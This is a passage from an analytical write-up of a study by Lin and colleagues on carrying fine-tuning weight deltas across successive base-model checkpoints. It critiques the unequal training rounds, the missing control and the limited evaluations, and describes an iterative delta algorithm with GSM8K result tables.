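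But the comparison with direct fine-tuning isn't equal. Each delta comes from a full round of fine-tuning on the same examples, so a model that starts from a delta and then trains has had two rounds, while the model it is compared with has had one. The results for checkpoint 5 suggest that this matters. Deltas 1 and 2, which did severe damage, led to slightly better final scores than delta 4, which worked almost perfectly. If a delta's value depended on how well it fitted the new base, delta 4 should have led to the better scores.

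The experiment lacks a control in which checkpoint 5 is fine-tuned for two rounds without any delta. If that model also reached about 78.7, the old deltas would have contributed nothing that longer training couldn't. This would matter to someone deciding whether to keep old deltas or train for longer, though it may not matter to a developer who already has the old delta, since the first round of training is already done.

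Tests on other tasks were limited. After delta 4 and fine-tuning, checkpoint 5 scored 82.1 on ASDiv, a set of elementary word problems, and 46.4 on TabMWP, a set of math problems about tables. Direct fine-tuning gave 81.8 and 48.5. On the hardest subset of GPQA, where guessing gives 25, scores across all the bases ranged from 19 to 33, so they are weak evidence of what the models had kept. Lin and colleagues didn't test whether these models still followed instructions or refused harmful requests.

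### Carrying a delta from version to version

A developer who updates a base repeatedly could keep adding and fine-tuning. Lin and colleagues turn this into an algorithm:

1. Fine-tune the first base and subtract its original weights to get a delta.
2. Add that delta to the next base and fine-tune the result.
3. Subtract the weights of this second base, without the delta, to get a new delta.
4. Repeat for every later base.

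The new delta contains the old one. If uᵢ is the change that fine-tuning makes at the i-th base, then

Δᵢ = Δᵢ₋₁ + uᵢ = u₁ + u₂ + … + uᵢ

so the fifth assistant carries the changes from five rounds of fine-tuning, each one made on a different base. The alternative is to take an ordinary delta, trained only on the previous checkpoint, and fine-tune once after adding it. The GSM8K results are below, with the number of rounds that went into each model in brackets.

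| Base | Direct fine-tuning | Previous delta, then fine-tuning | Iterative algorithm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checkpoint 3 | 60.4 (1) | 62.7 (2) | 67.0 (3) |
| Checkpoint 4 | 75.7 (1) | 77.6 (2) | 77.3 (4) |
| Checkpoint 5 | 75.6 (1) | 77.2 (2) | 77.5 (5) |

The iterative algorithm clearly beats the simpler method only at checkpoint 3. On the two later bases, the two methods are within 0.3 points of each other, or about four questions. The iterative algorithm beats direct fine-tuning everywhere, but it uses three to five times as much fine-tuning.

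Whether the comparison is fair depends on the question. A developer who fine-tunes every new version anyway runs one round per release with either direct fine-tuning or the iterative algorithm, so the algorithm's extra points require no extra training. Repeating the middle method at every release takes two rounds, because the developer also has to fine-tune each base directly to make the delta for the next one. The comparison is weak evidence that old deltas hold something valuable, because checkpoint 3 might have reached 67.0 after three rounds of direct fine-tuning.

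Repeated addition could also do harm that GSM8K doesn't measure. The total change to the weights may grow with each round, and Springer and colleagues found that larger changes do more damage to a model's general abilities, especially after long pretraining. Five rounds on mathematics problems might leave a model that is good at mathematics but worse at much else. A developer using the algorithm should therefore rerun the tests of instruction-following, chat and refusals at every release, and every few releases should compare the model with one post-trained from scratch on the new base.
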